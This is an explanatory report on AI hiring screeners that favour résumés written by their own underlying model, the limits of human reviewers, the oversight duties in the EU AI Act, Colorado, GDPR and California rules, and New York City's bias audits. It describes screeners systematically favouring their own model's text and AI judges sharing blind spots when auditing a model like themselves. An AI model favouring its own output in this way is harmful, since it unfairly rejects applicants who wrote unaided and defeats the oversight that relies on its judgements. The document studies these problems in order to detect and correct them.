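Even a reviewer with enough time may overlook the five wrongly rejected applicants because they are so rare. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of research on attention, describes how people monitoring for rare events become less likely to notice them over time, which can lead to missed threats at security checkpoints. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images. If recruiters missed wrongly rejected applicants at that rate, they would find two or three of the five by reading all 960 rejections.

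Adding reviewers didn't help. If each person is right with probability q, the majority of three is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is lower than q whenever q is below one half. Changing the feedback did help in a later experiment on a commercial labelling platform. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images were cancerous, even though only 20% of the real ones were. An employer could similarly mix résumés that a panel has already judged worthy of the shortlist into the sample of rejections, then tell reviewers which ones they missed. However, students looking at cells are a distant comparison, and nobody seems to have tried this with recruiters.

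People can also overlook frequent errors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, classify 40 heart recordings with an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% of them reported that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly whether it had changed. Judging each recording before seeing the AI's answer brought no overall improvement, whereas Agudo and colleagues found a partial benefit. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such failures, using tools that track results across many patients. The same probably applies to employers and vendors.

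### Correcting cases and correcting the system

Even if the employer finds a skew and a reviewer reinstates two of the five people, the model will treat the next 1,000 applicants in the same way. Over 20 such vacancies, about 100 people would lose a place because of the bias.

Appeals have the same weakness. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If 5% of the 960 rejected applicants appealed, regardless of how strong their applications were, the appeals would include one of the five in about one of every four vacancies. Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured by Cigna, pursued a $350 claim through two internal decisions and an outside review, which took seven months. Cigna paid his bill, but the outside reviewer had ruled only on his blood test, not on the system that had rejected the claim.

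Changing the model, the prompt or the voting rule affects every later decision, so the employer has to test again afterwards. If the change reduces the bias, the new test needs more matched pairs to detect what remains. Before any remedy, an auditor would need about nine pairs to detect GPT-4o's gap of 82 points. After the instruction to ignore authorship reduced the gap to 61 points, the auditor would need about 19 pairs, and after the majority vote reduced it to 30, about 85. An employer that repeated its original nine-pair test could easily conclude that the bias had disappeared.

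Earlier rejections stand unless someone re-examines them. After 20 vacancies there would be 19,200 rejected applications, which would take 1,600 hours to read carefully. The employer could instead run the corrected screener on the old applications and have people read only the rejected ones it shortlists. Some would be shortlisted by chance, since Privacy International found that one product gave identical CVs different scores. Running the old screener a second time would show how much the shortlists change without any correction. Most of the jobs would be filled by then, so the practical remedy for a wrongly rejected applicant may be an invitation to interview for the next vacancy.

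## What laws ask of the human reviewer

A rejected applicant can seldom make an employer look at an application again, but some laws will soon require employers to provide human review. The main ones for hiring are the EU's AI Act and a Colorado statute, Senate Bill 26-189. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's rules on automated decisions instead restrict decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement, so an employer can often avoid these restrictions by adding a reviewer.

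The four laws differ in what the reviewer must know and be able to do. None of them mentions self-preference or sets a minimum time for a review.

| Law | Role of human review | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must be able to do | Applies to hiring from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required | The system's capacities and limitations, how to read its output, the risk of automation bias | Disregard or reverse the output, stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
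| Colorado SB 26-189 | Required if a rejected applicant asks, where commercially reasonable | The tool's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors | Approve, modify or override the decision | 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Can take a decision outside the article | Not specified | Not specified | May 2018 |
| California's rules | Can take a tool outside the rules | How to interpret and use the output | Make or change the decision | 1 January 2027 |

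### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, including tools for recruiting and selecting people. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, puts CV-ranking tools in this class even when recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are still a primary input to the decision. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the Commission's draft guidelines the same way, and warns employers in its *Employment Spotlight* that adding a "human in the loop" will not by itself change a system's classification.

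According to the Commission, the recruitment category does not include software that helps candidates tailor their CVs. The oversight rules therefore cover the model that judges a CV but not the one that helped write it.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, deals with how the *provider*, usually the vendor, designs the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

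- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely.

The duty to enable monitoring comes closest to giving an employer what it would need to find self-preference. But a vendor could probably meet that duty by showing each candidate's score and the reasons for it, and self-preference can't be seen in individual scores. A vendor that has never tested for self-preference also has no such limitation to disclose. The point about automation bias requires only that reviewers can stay aware of that bias. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, a specific warning was not enough to prevent discrimination.

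It is also unclear whether self-preference poses the kind of risk that Article 14 addresses, which is a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant who loses an interview because someone else happened to use the chatbot the screener favours has suffered an injustice, but not obviously a breach of a fundamental right. The case for a breach would be stronger if, for example, the people who wrote unaided were disproportionately older, because the screener's preference could then amount to age discrimination.

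*Article 26* requires the employer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could include enough time to read the files, but the article also leaves the employer free to organise its own resources. An employer that gave a trained recruiter 36 seconds per application might therefore claim to comply.

Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. This could discourage testing. An employer may have nothing to report if it never runs a matched-pair test, but if it runs one and finds a strong preference, it may have to stop using a product it has paid for.

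Employers that control the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. An employer with 20 vacancies a year like the one in the earlier example would have logs for about ten shortlists, assuming the logs include the rankings. Ten shortlists are enough to detect the example's bias with an accurate record of authorship, but not with readers' guesses.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, but no similar rule applies to hiring. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, except in some policing and border cases.

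### When the EU rules reach hiring

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to hiring from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU product rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the 2027 date applies to employment systems.

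Even then, many screening products may be exempt. For systems already on the market before December 2027, the rules apply only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but there is no such deadline for private employers. How many products are exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. Talenteria, for example, has already moved its product to the GPT-5 family, and a recruiter might not notice such a switch.

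The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's "AI literacy", but the new Article 4 does not require them to "guarantee any specific level" of it. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent. A new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets employers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases. It does not oblige them to look for those biases. An audit for self-preference would rarely need such data, because the missing information is who wrote each text.

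The part of the Act that could help most with that is Article 50(2), which is outside the oversight rules. It requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The Omnibus gave providers of systems that were on the market before August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. If the marks survive when an applicant pastes a summary into a résumé, employers could obtain part of an authorship record without guessing.

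However, the mark has to show that a text is artificial, but not which model wrote it, so it would help more with measuring a general preference for model-written text than with self-preference. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, which could cover much of the polishing that models still favoured in the study by Xu and colleagues. A statistical mark in the choice of words would also be hard to detect in a 50-word summary, for the same reason that detection software struggles with short texts.

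### Scores that settle the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Employers may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. They then usually have to let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result.

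In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the exception created by the word "solely". That exception seems easy to claim, since nearly every employer can point to a person somewhere in the process. In the case, a lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA produced the score automatically but did not decide on the loan. The court ruled that producing the score was already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

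TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains the court's two main reasons. First, a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so the later human step changed little. Second, if only the lender's decision had counted, applicants could not have got an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed them one and the lender did not know how the score worked. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

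The same reasoning could extend to a vendor if recruiters nearly always follow its hiring scores. An employer that reads only the model's shortlist is in an even weaker position. In the example with 1,000 applicants, nobody reads the other 960 applications, so the employer has hardly any human decision to point to.

An employer can draw less strongly on a score without correcting its bias. Suppose a shortlist has 25 people who wrote their applications with the screener's model and 15 who wrote unaided. A recruiter removes a fifth of each group because of salary demands or location, leaving 20 and 12. Overruling the model eight times looks like independent judgement, but the model's users still outnumber the others by the same ratio. The court's test measures how much influence a score has, and a biased score with only moderate influence can still keep people from getting interviews.

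An explanation of the system's logic might not reveal self-preference. A vendor could truthfully say that its model compares each CV with the job description and scores skills and experience. Self-preference is a pattern in the results, so a vendor can't describe it without having measured it.

### Colorado's standard for a meaningful review

Colorado has the most detailed definition of a good review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, replaced the state's 2024 AI law before that law took effect. It dropped the impact assessments that would have required employers to examine a system's risks in advance. Employers must instead give notice, explain rejections, allow corrections and offer human review.

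The statute covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, including by ranking or scoring people, so an employer cannot avoid it by leaving the final choice to a recruiter. Its list of covered areas includes employment and education but not peer review of research papers, and it excludes product recommendations.

An employer must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the tool's role in the decision and explain how to request more information and a review. A *meaningful human review* requires a person with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, who:

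- "considers relevant, available primary evidence"
- "is trained to conduct the review"
- "does not default to the system output"
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations and types of input, and the principal factors behind it.

The requirement to consider primary evidence is probably the most useful for a wrongly rejected applicant. The reviewer has to go back to the résumé and to any work samples or references the employer has that the model may not have used.

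The ban on defaulting to the model's output is harder to enforce, because a reviewer who upholds 100 rejections in a row may have deferred to it or may have agreed with it each time. A judgement recorded before the reviewer saw the model's verdict would be better evidence, but the statute doesn't require one.

Knowing the "principal factors" also would not expose self-preference if the vendor had never tested for it. Vendors must disclose only the limitations they know about, so they have little incentive to look for new ones. Employers have equally little incentive to do so under the AI Act.

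The right to correct mistakes does not help here, because it covers inaccurate personal data and not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A plain résumé can lose to a polished one even when every detail in it is accurate, so the applicant has to ask for a review of the whole decision.

Employers must provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 5% of the 960 rejected applicants asked for one, the reviewer would need about four hours at five minutes per file, plus a little over three hours to read the 40 shortlisted applications for comparison. An employer could hardly call that unreasonable. If half of the rejected applicants asked, the total would be about 43 hours for one vacancy, and the employer might argue that this was unreasonable.

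Some of the statute's record-keeping rules would be more useful to an auditor than to a reviewer. Vendors must notify employers of updates likely to materially affect the tool's output, including changes to the model's parameters. Without this notice, an employer may not know that an earlier audit no longer applies. Employers must keep records for at least three years, which would cover 60 vacancies at 20 a year. However, they only have to keep records reasonably necessary to show compliance, which might not include full rankings.

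Rejected applicants can also ask for the name, version and developer of the tool. They may get only the vendor's name, because a company does not count as a developer of a hiring product if its general-purpose model is used in that product without the company's actual knowledge.

Colorado's attorney general has until 1 January 2027, when the main duties begin, to adopt rules on the explanations and the reviews. The attorney general must first invite written comments and hold at least one public hearing. The rules could settle what a reviewer must do to avoid defaulting to the output. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties, and until 2030 must usually give an employer 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The legislature assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post in 2026–27 and budgeted $46,190 for it. Enforcement will probably depend on complaints, and few people are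 likely to complain about a bias they cannot see.

### California's exception for human involvement

The California privacy agency's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must give people notice, provide information on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

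Under the CPPA rules quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to "review and analyze" it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. As the National Law Review explains, a business that meets these requirements can use the technology without taking on the rules' other duties.

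This is a stricter test than having someone approve a list. A recruiter who reads the 40 shortlisted applications has not analysed the 960 rejections, so the exception probably wouldn't cover them. But the definition that Faegre Drinker quotes does not require the reviewer to know the system's limitations, as Colorado's does, and it sets no minimum time. At 31 seconds each, the typical time for Lerner and Bergman's recruiters, someone could look at all 960 in just over eight hours.

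If a regulator accepted reading at that speed as analysis, the employer would have no further duties to applicants under these rules, not even to tell them that a model had scored their applications. Applicants would lose the information that might prompt them to question a rejection, in exchange for a quick review by someone who probably could not detect self-preference. Colorado's notice requirement has no such exception.

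### Ben Green's objection

Human review is worth requiring even if it misses most self-preference. It makes a named person answerable for a decision when the employer might otherwise blame the vendor, and the vendor might blame the model. A person can also take account of unusual circumstances, such as a career break that a model has scored incorrectly. And people who suspect a mistake need someone with the power to reverse it, because an audit that finds a screener fair on average doesn't correct errors in individual applications.

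Ben Green, who co-wrote *Disparate Interactions*, the study of courtroom risk scores, argues that such duties can do harm when governments use algorithms. In his view, policies give people a task that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the person who approved the decision takes the blame, while those who chose the system escape it. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

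Green would put the burden on institutions. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an institution would first have to justify and evaluate the system it wants to use, then submit its plan for democratic review and approval. This suits government agencies better than private firms, because no elected body approves a firm's hiring software. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work but gives the representatives no veto.

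One reply to Green is that human review sometimes works. Danish recruiters reduced the gender imbalance in an AI's list of candidates, and child welfare workers in Allegheny County narrowed a racial gap. Both cases are weaker evidence that review corrects self-preference, because a recruiter may favour the same kind of prose as the model.

Defenders can also point out that under these laws, human review does not replace other safeguards. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a vendor has met the AI Act's other requirements. Under Colorado's statute, complying with it is no defence to a claim under other laws, including those against discrimination. This rule answers part of Green's objection, since an employer cannot escape a discrimination claim by pointing to its reviewer. The rule offers less protection against self-preference, because how someone wrote a résumé is not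 in itself a protected characteristic.

Green's objection seems strongest where having a reviewer frees the employer from other duties, as in California and to some extent under the GDPR. Employers there have a reason to appoint a reviewer even if the review corrects nothing. In Colorado, employers must notify applicants and explain rejections even with a reviewer, so a poor review does less damage.

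Lawmakers could meet much of the objection by requiring evidence that review works. For example, an employer could mix known wrongful rejections into its reviewers' files and report how many the reviewers overturned. If half of those applications were written by people and half by the screener's own model, the results would also show whether reviewers corrected errors against one group less often. None of the four laws requires this. New York City requires an independent test of hiring tools, but that test examines the tools' results by race and sex. It does not test the reviewers or consider who wrote the applications.

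## What mandatory bias audits have shown, and who should audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, offers the longest record of what happens when a government makes employers audit their hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. These audits compare applicants by race and sex, so they cannot detect self-preference, but most of what has gone wrong with them could also go wrong with an audit that does test for it.

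### What the city requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), auditors are not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose the auditor and pay the fee. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

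The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply, and the tool selects 40 men (20%) and 24 women (16%). The impact ratio for women is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is generally treated as evidence of adverse impact. The city sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 has met this law's requirements once it publishes the figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

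For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large gap at the cutoff employers use. If two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves, and 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.82, which looks acceptable. But if the employer interviews only the top 4%, the ratio drops to about 0.58.

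### Why a test by race and sex misses self-preference

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants for 40 places, the screener is 60% more likely to shortlist people who used its own model. If half of the men and half of the women used that model, men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted. A published audit would include the impact ratio by sex, which is 1, but not the ratio between people who wrote unaided and people who used the model, which is about 0.63.

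The bias could show up indirectly if men and women used the model at different rates, but the difference would have to be large. If 60% of men and 40% of women used it, the impact ratio for women would be 0.91, and if 80% of men and 30% of women did, the ratio would fall just below 0.8. Even then, the result would look like sex discrimination, and an employer that responded by removing names from the résumés would not fix the cause.

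An auditor could add a test for self-preference without changing the law, because the statute says a bias audit "shall include but not be limited to" testing for race and sex. But the department's rules require *historical data*, meaning records of real applicants, and these seldom show who or what wrote a résumé. Employers may rely on *test data* only if they have too few records for a statistically significant audit. The matched pairs that would reveal self-preference are test data, so they could supplement the required audit but not replace it.

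Running matched pairs also requires access to the screener. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor who wants to create test data must at least be able to submit inputs and see the results. The city's law does not guarantee auditors that access.

### How many employers published an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates, including 11 that had done both. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email or post. The sample also consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates.

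The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers used the same screening model, one could escape the law by saying that its recruiters give more weight to something else. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, falls outside it or uses no such tool.

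The audits that were published looked favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is hearsay from people who did not name their clients, but it fits the incentives. The city's fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while a poor impact ratio could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case worth much more.

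Employers might have less reason to hide the results of an audit for self-preference. A preference for text from a particular chatbot isn't in itself unlawful discrimination, so a bad result would seldom expose an employer to the same kind of lawsuit. It would still be embarrassing, and an employer that could decide for itself whether the audit requirement applied might prefer not to do one.

### What the published audits contained

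For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every published audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is worse than the earlier count of nine ratios in 386, but the new figure counts audits rather than ratios, and an audit with one low ratio may contain a dozen acceptable ones.

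Some of the audits could not have revealed a bias. About 16% of the reports used test data, for which the city sets no standards. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results did not reflect how the tool treats people. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. A rule that required a self-preference test without specifying the test texts would allow the same problem, because an auditor could use a model to write the supposedly human résumés.

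Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all of the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

Lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

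In the example with 150 women, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 24 out of 200, or 12%, and their impact ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.85. Across the published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under such extreme assumptions. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

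Almost every applicant would be in the unknown group for authorship. The department forbids auditors from using software to infer an applicant's race or sex. If it applied the same rule to authorship, auditors could not use a detector to sort past applications, and matched pairs would be almost the only method left.

The reports also made it hard to tell what the auditor had tested. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. Without a version number, they often could not tell whether a tool had changed from one year's audit to the next. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024. An audit of self-preference would also have to name the version of the underlying model.

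### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

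Nobody has established that all 17 potential violations were actual violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that they concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and so would benefit from stricter enforcement. The city noticed all 32 companies because they had published something. Neither review shows how many employers should have published an audit but did not.

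The city relied mainly on complaints, and few people complained. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Self-preference would produce even fewer complaints, because applicants can suspect racial bias when they see who gets hired but have no comparable way to suspect that a screener preferred another chatbot's prose.

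The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the city's technology office, check that employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. New York City has since passed another law, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

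### Racial gaps that pooled results hid

Even an honest, complete audit can miss a bias if it combines too many kinds of job. New York's rules let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several companies using the same tool, provided the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool. The companies need not be hiring for similar positions.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this can make. The Stanford-led team obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and a separate model for each role usually decided whether to recommend them.

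Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest of these rates gives an impact ratio of 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% met both conditions, but these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

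Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for general readers, explains the discrepancy with an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and White applicants for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 60% of Black and 45% of White applicants for warehouse work, and 35% of Black and 50% of White applicants for finance. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, the pooled rate is 47.5% for both groups, which gives a perfect impact ratio of 1. In finance alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7.

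The study has limits as evidence about current hiring tools. It covers one vendor, whose models scored games rather than résumés, and most applicants did not state their race. The researchers had no outside measure of who would have done the job well. Adverse impact also does not by itself make a tool illegal. The arithmetic of pooling still applies to any screener.

Pooling results can hide self-preference at least as easily, because Xu and colleagues found that it varied by occupation and by the pair of models compared. A vendor could report an average close to zero for a product that strongly favours users of one chatbot in sales and users of another in engineering.

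Testing each occupation separately costs more. Detecting a screener that picks its own text 60% of the time takes 194 matched pairs per test, so 24 occupations would take 4,656 pairs. If three people spent five minutes reading each version of every résumé, that would take about 2,300 hours. Few employers would pay for that, but a vendor could spread the cost across its customers. The auditor would also need to correct for running many tests, as Bommasani and colleagues did. Without that correction, 24 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average if the screener had no preference.

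Auditing one employer at a time can also miss harm that builds up across employers. If a person applies to ten employers that all use products from the same vendor, the ten decisions are not really independent. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics were rejected for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. Someone who writes without AI help could be repeatedly disadvantaged in the same way wherever employers' products run on similar language models, even if the effect at each employer is small.

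### Who is in a position to audit

New York City requires employers to arrange an audit, though they often know the least about the model. Wright and colleagues explain that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere. An audit for self-preference needs information held by several organisations, each of which has reasons to find a fault or overlook it. The table compares these organisations.

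| Possible auditor | Can it see the model and prompt? | Can it see rejected applications? | Can it tell who or what wrote them? | What it gains or loses by finding a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Usually both | Usually, if it hosts them | No, but it can build matched pairs | Can improve the product, but may lose sales |
| Deployer | Often neither | Yes | Only by asking applicants | May hire better people, but may have to replace a tool it has paid for |
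| Auditor paid by the deployer | Only if the vendor cooperates | Those the deployer provides | No, but it can build matched pairs | May earn a reputation for rigour, but risks losing the client |
| Developer of the underlying model | The model, and the prompt if it runs on the developer's servers | Only as text sent to the model, if contracts allow it to look | In part, from its chatbot's logs, if privacy terms allow | Can improve the model, but may lose business from vendors and applicants |
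| Regulator | If the law lets it demand them | If the law lets it demand them | No, but it can commission matched pairs | No sales to lose, but more cases to pursue with limited staff |
| Outside researchers | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | No, but they can build matched pairs | Can publish, but may lose access to data |
| Applicants | No | Only their own | Only their own | May get another hearing, but must spend time and may annoy an employer |

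If someone writes a résumé with a developer's chatbot and the employer screens it with the same developer's model, the developer may briefly handle both the conversation and the submitted résumé. In principle, it could use them to assemble part of an authorship record that nobody else has. But it would have to search private conversations, which users would reasonably object to, and it would learn nothing about résumés written with competitors' chatbots. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because a screener that favours its chatbot's text gives applicants a reason to subscribe. If the screening vendor runs an open model on its own servers, the developer doesn't see the screening at all.

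Hiring an outside firm does not remove the conflicts of interest. The firm depends on its client for the next contract and on the vendor for access, and it may lose work to firms that find fewer problems. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution in which both third-party auditors and the companies they inspected reported false data.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that freedom from financial ties is only one of three kinds of independence an auditor should have. The auditor should also avoid relying on the same model as the system it tests, and should have evidence the audited company could not have altered. They grade each kind from 0 to 3 and give the audit the lowest of the three grades, so an auditor with no financial ties who uses the screener's own model to judge résumés would still score poorly. They designed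 the scheme for AI agents that act with little supervision, and say that a tool that scores applications for a human decision-maker needs only a conventional audit. Their point about shared models still applies directly to self-preference.

Suppose an auditor uses several AI judges, all built on the screener's model, to provide the reference judgements. Let γ be the chance that a fault escapes all of them because of something they share, and q the chance that each one otherwise misses it independently. The chance that all k judges miss the fault is

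γ + (1 − γ)q^k

If γ is 30% and q is 20%, one judge misses the fault 44% of the time and three judges all miss it 31% of the time. Adding more judges never brings the figure below 30%. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. Human reviewers share none of the model's components, although they can also favour polished prose.

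No single organisation in the table has both the access and the motive to do the whole job. The most practical way to divide it would be for the vendor to test each new model before release, since it can run thousands of comparisons cheaply. An auditor chosen by neither the vendor nor the employer could then repeat a sample of those tests with texts the vendor had not seen. Employers could supply rejected applications to check that the test material resembled real ones. A levy on vendors could pay for the auditor. This arrangement would cost more than New York's system and would need a law that applies to vendors.

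### Adding self-preference to required audits

Xu and colleagues propose that third-party audits of hiring systems include measures of self-preference. They argue that current fairness rules address differences between demographic groups and so miss a bias that arises when one AI system judges another's output. New York could probably adopt the idea most easily, since it already requires bias audits and its statute allows further tests.

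A required audit should include the second writing model described in the audit protocol and report results for each occupation. If the audit compared only the screener's own text with a person's, an employer who got a bad result might switch to another company's model and find that unaided applicants did no better.

Vendors choose the model and the prompt, which both affect the size of the preference, so they share responsibility for it even though they might object that they can't control how applicants write. A stronger objection is that the evidence on current models is thin, so a legal threshold set today would be arbitrary. Requiring vendors to publish their results, without a pass mark, would at least produce that evidence. New York's experience suggests that this would work only if vendors had to file every result with a regulator, because those who can keep bad results private tend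 to do so.

### Accredited auditors and official test sets

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with several levels of certification, specialist endorsements and penalties for poor work. The paper concerns companies that build the most advanced models, but hiring audits also lack accreditation, and anyone who meets New York's definition of independence can sign one. Accreditation might have excluded the auditor who used random scores. However, clients would still pay their auditors, and a certified auditor could still lose a client by reporting bad results.

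The proposal also considers legal protection for auditors, who may fear being sued by companies that dispute their findings. It cautions that a badly drafted protection could leave nobody liable for harm that an audit should have caught. Employers, meanwhile, want to keep their own published audits from being used to sue them. Wright and colleagues note that no US federal body offers this protection. Granting it might bring more bad results into the open while weakening the claims of people whom a tool had treated unfairly.

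Clearer standards might help as much as better-qualified auditors. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that auditors check a system against criteria fixed in advance, as financial auditors do, and applies the method to New York's law. Its authors have carried out audits under that law, which gives them practical knowledge and a commercial interest in the method. In audits for self-preference, the criteria could specify the number of matched pairs, the age of the human-written texts, the second writing model and how human reviewers judge quality.

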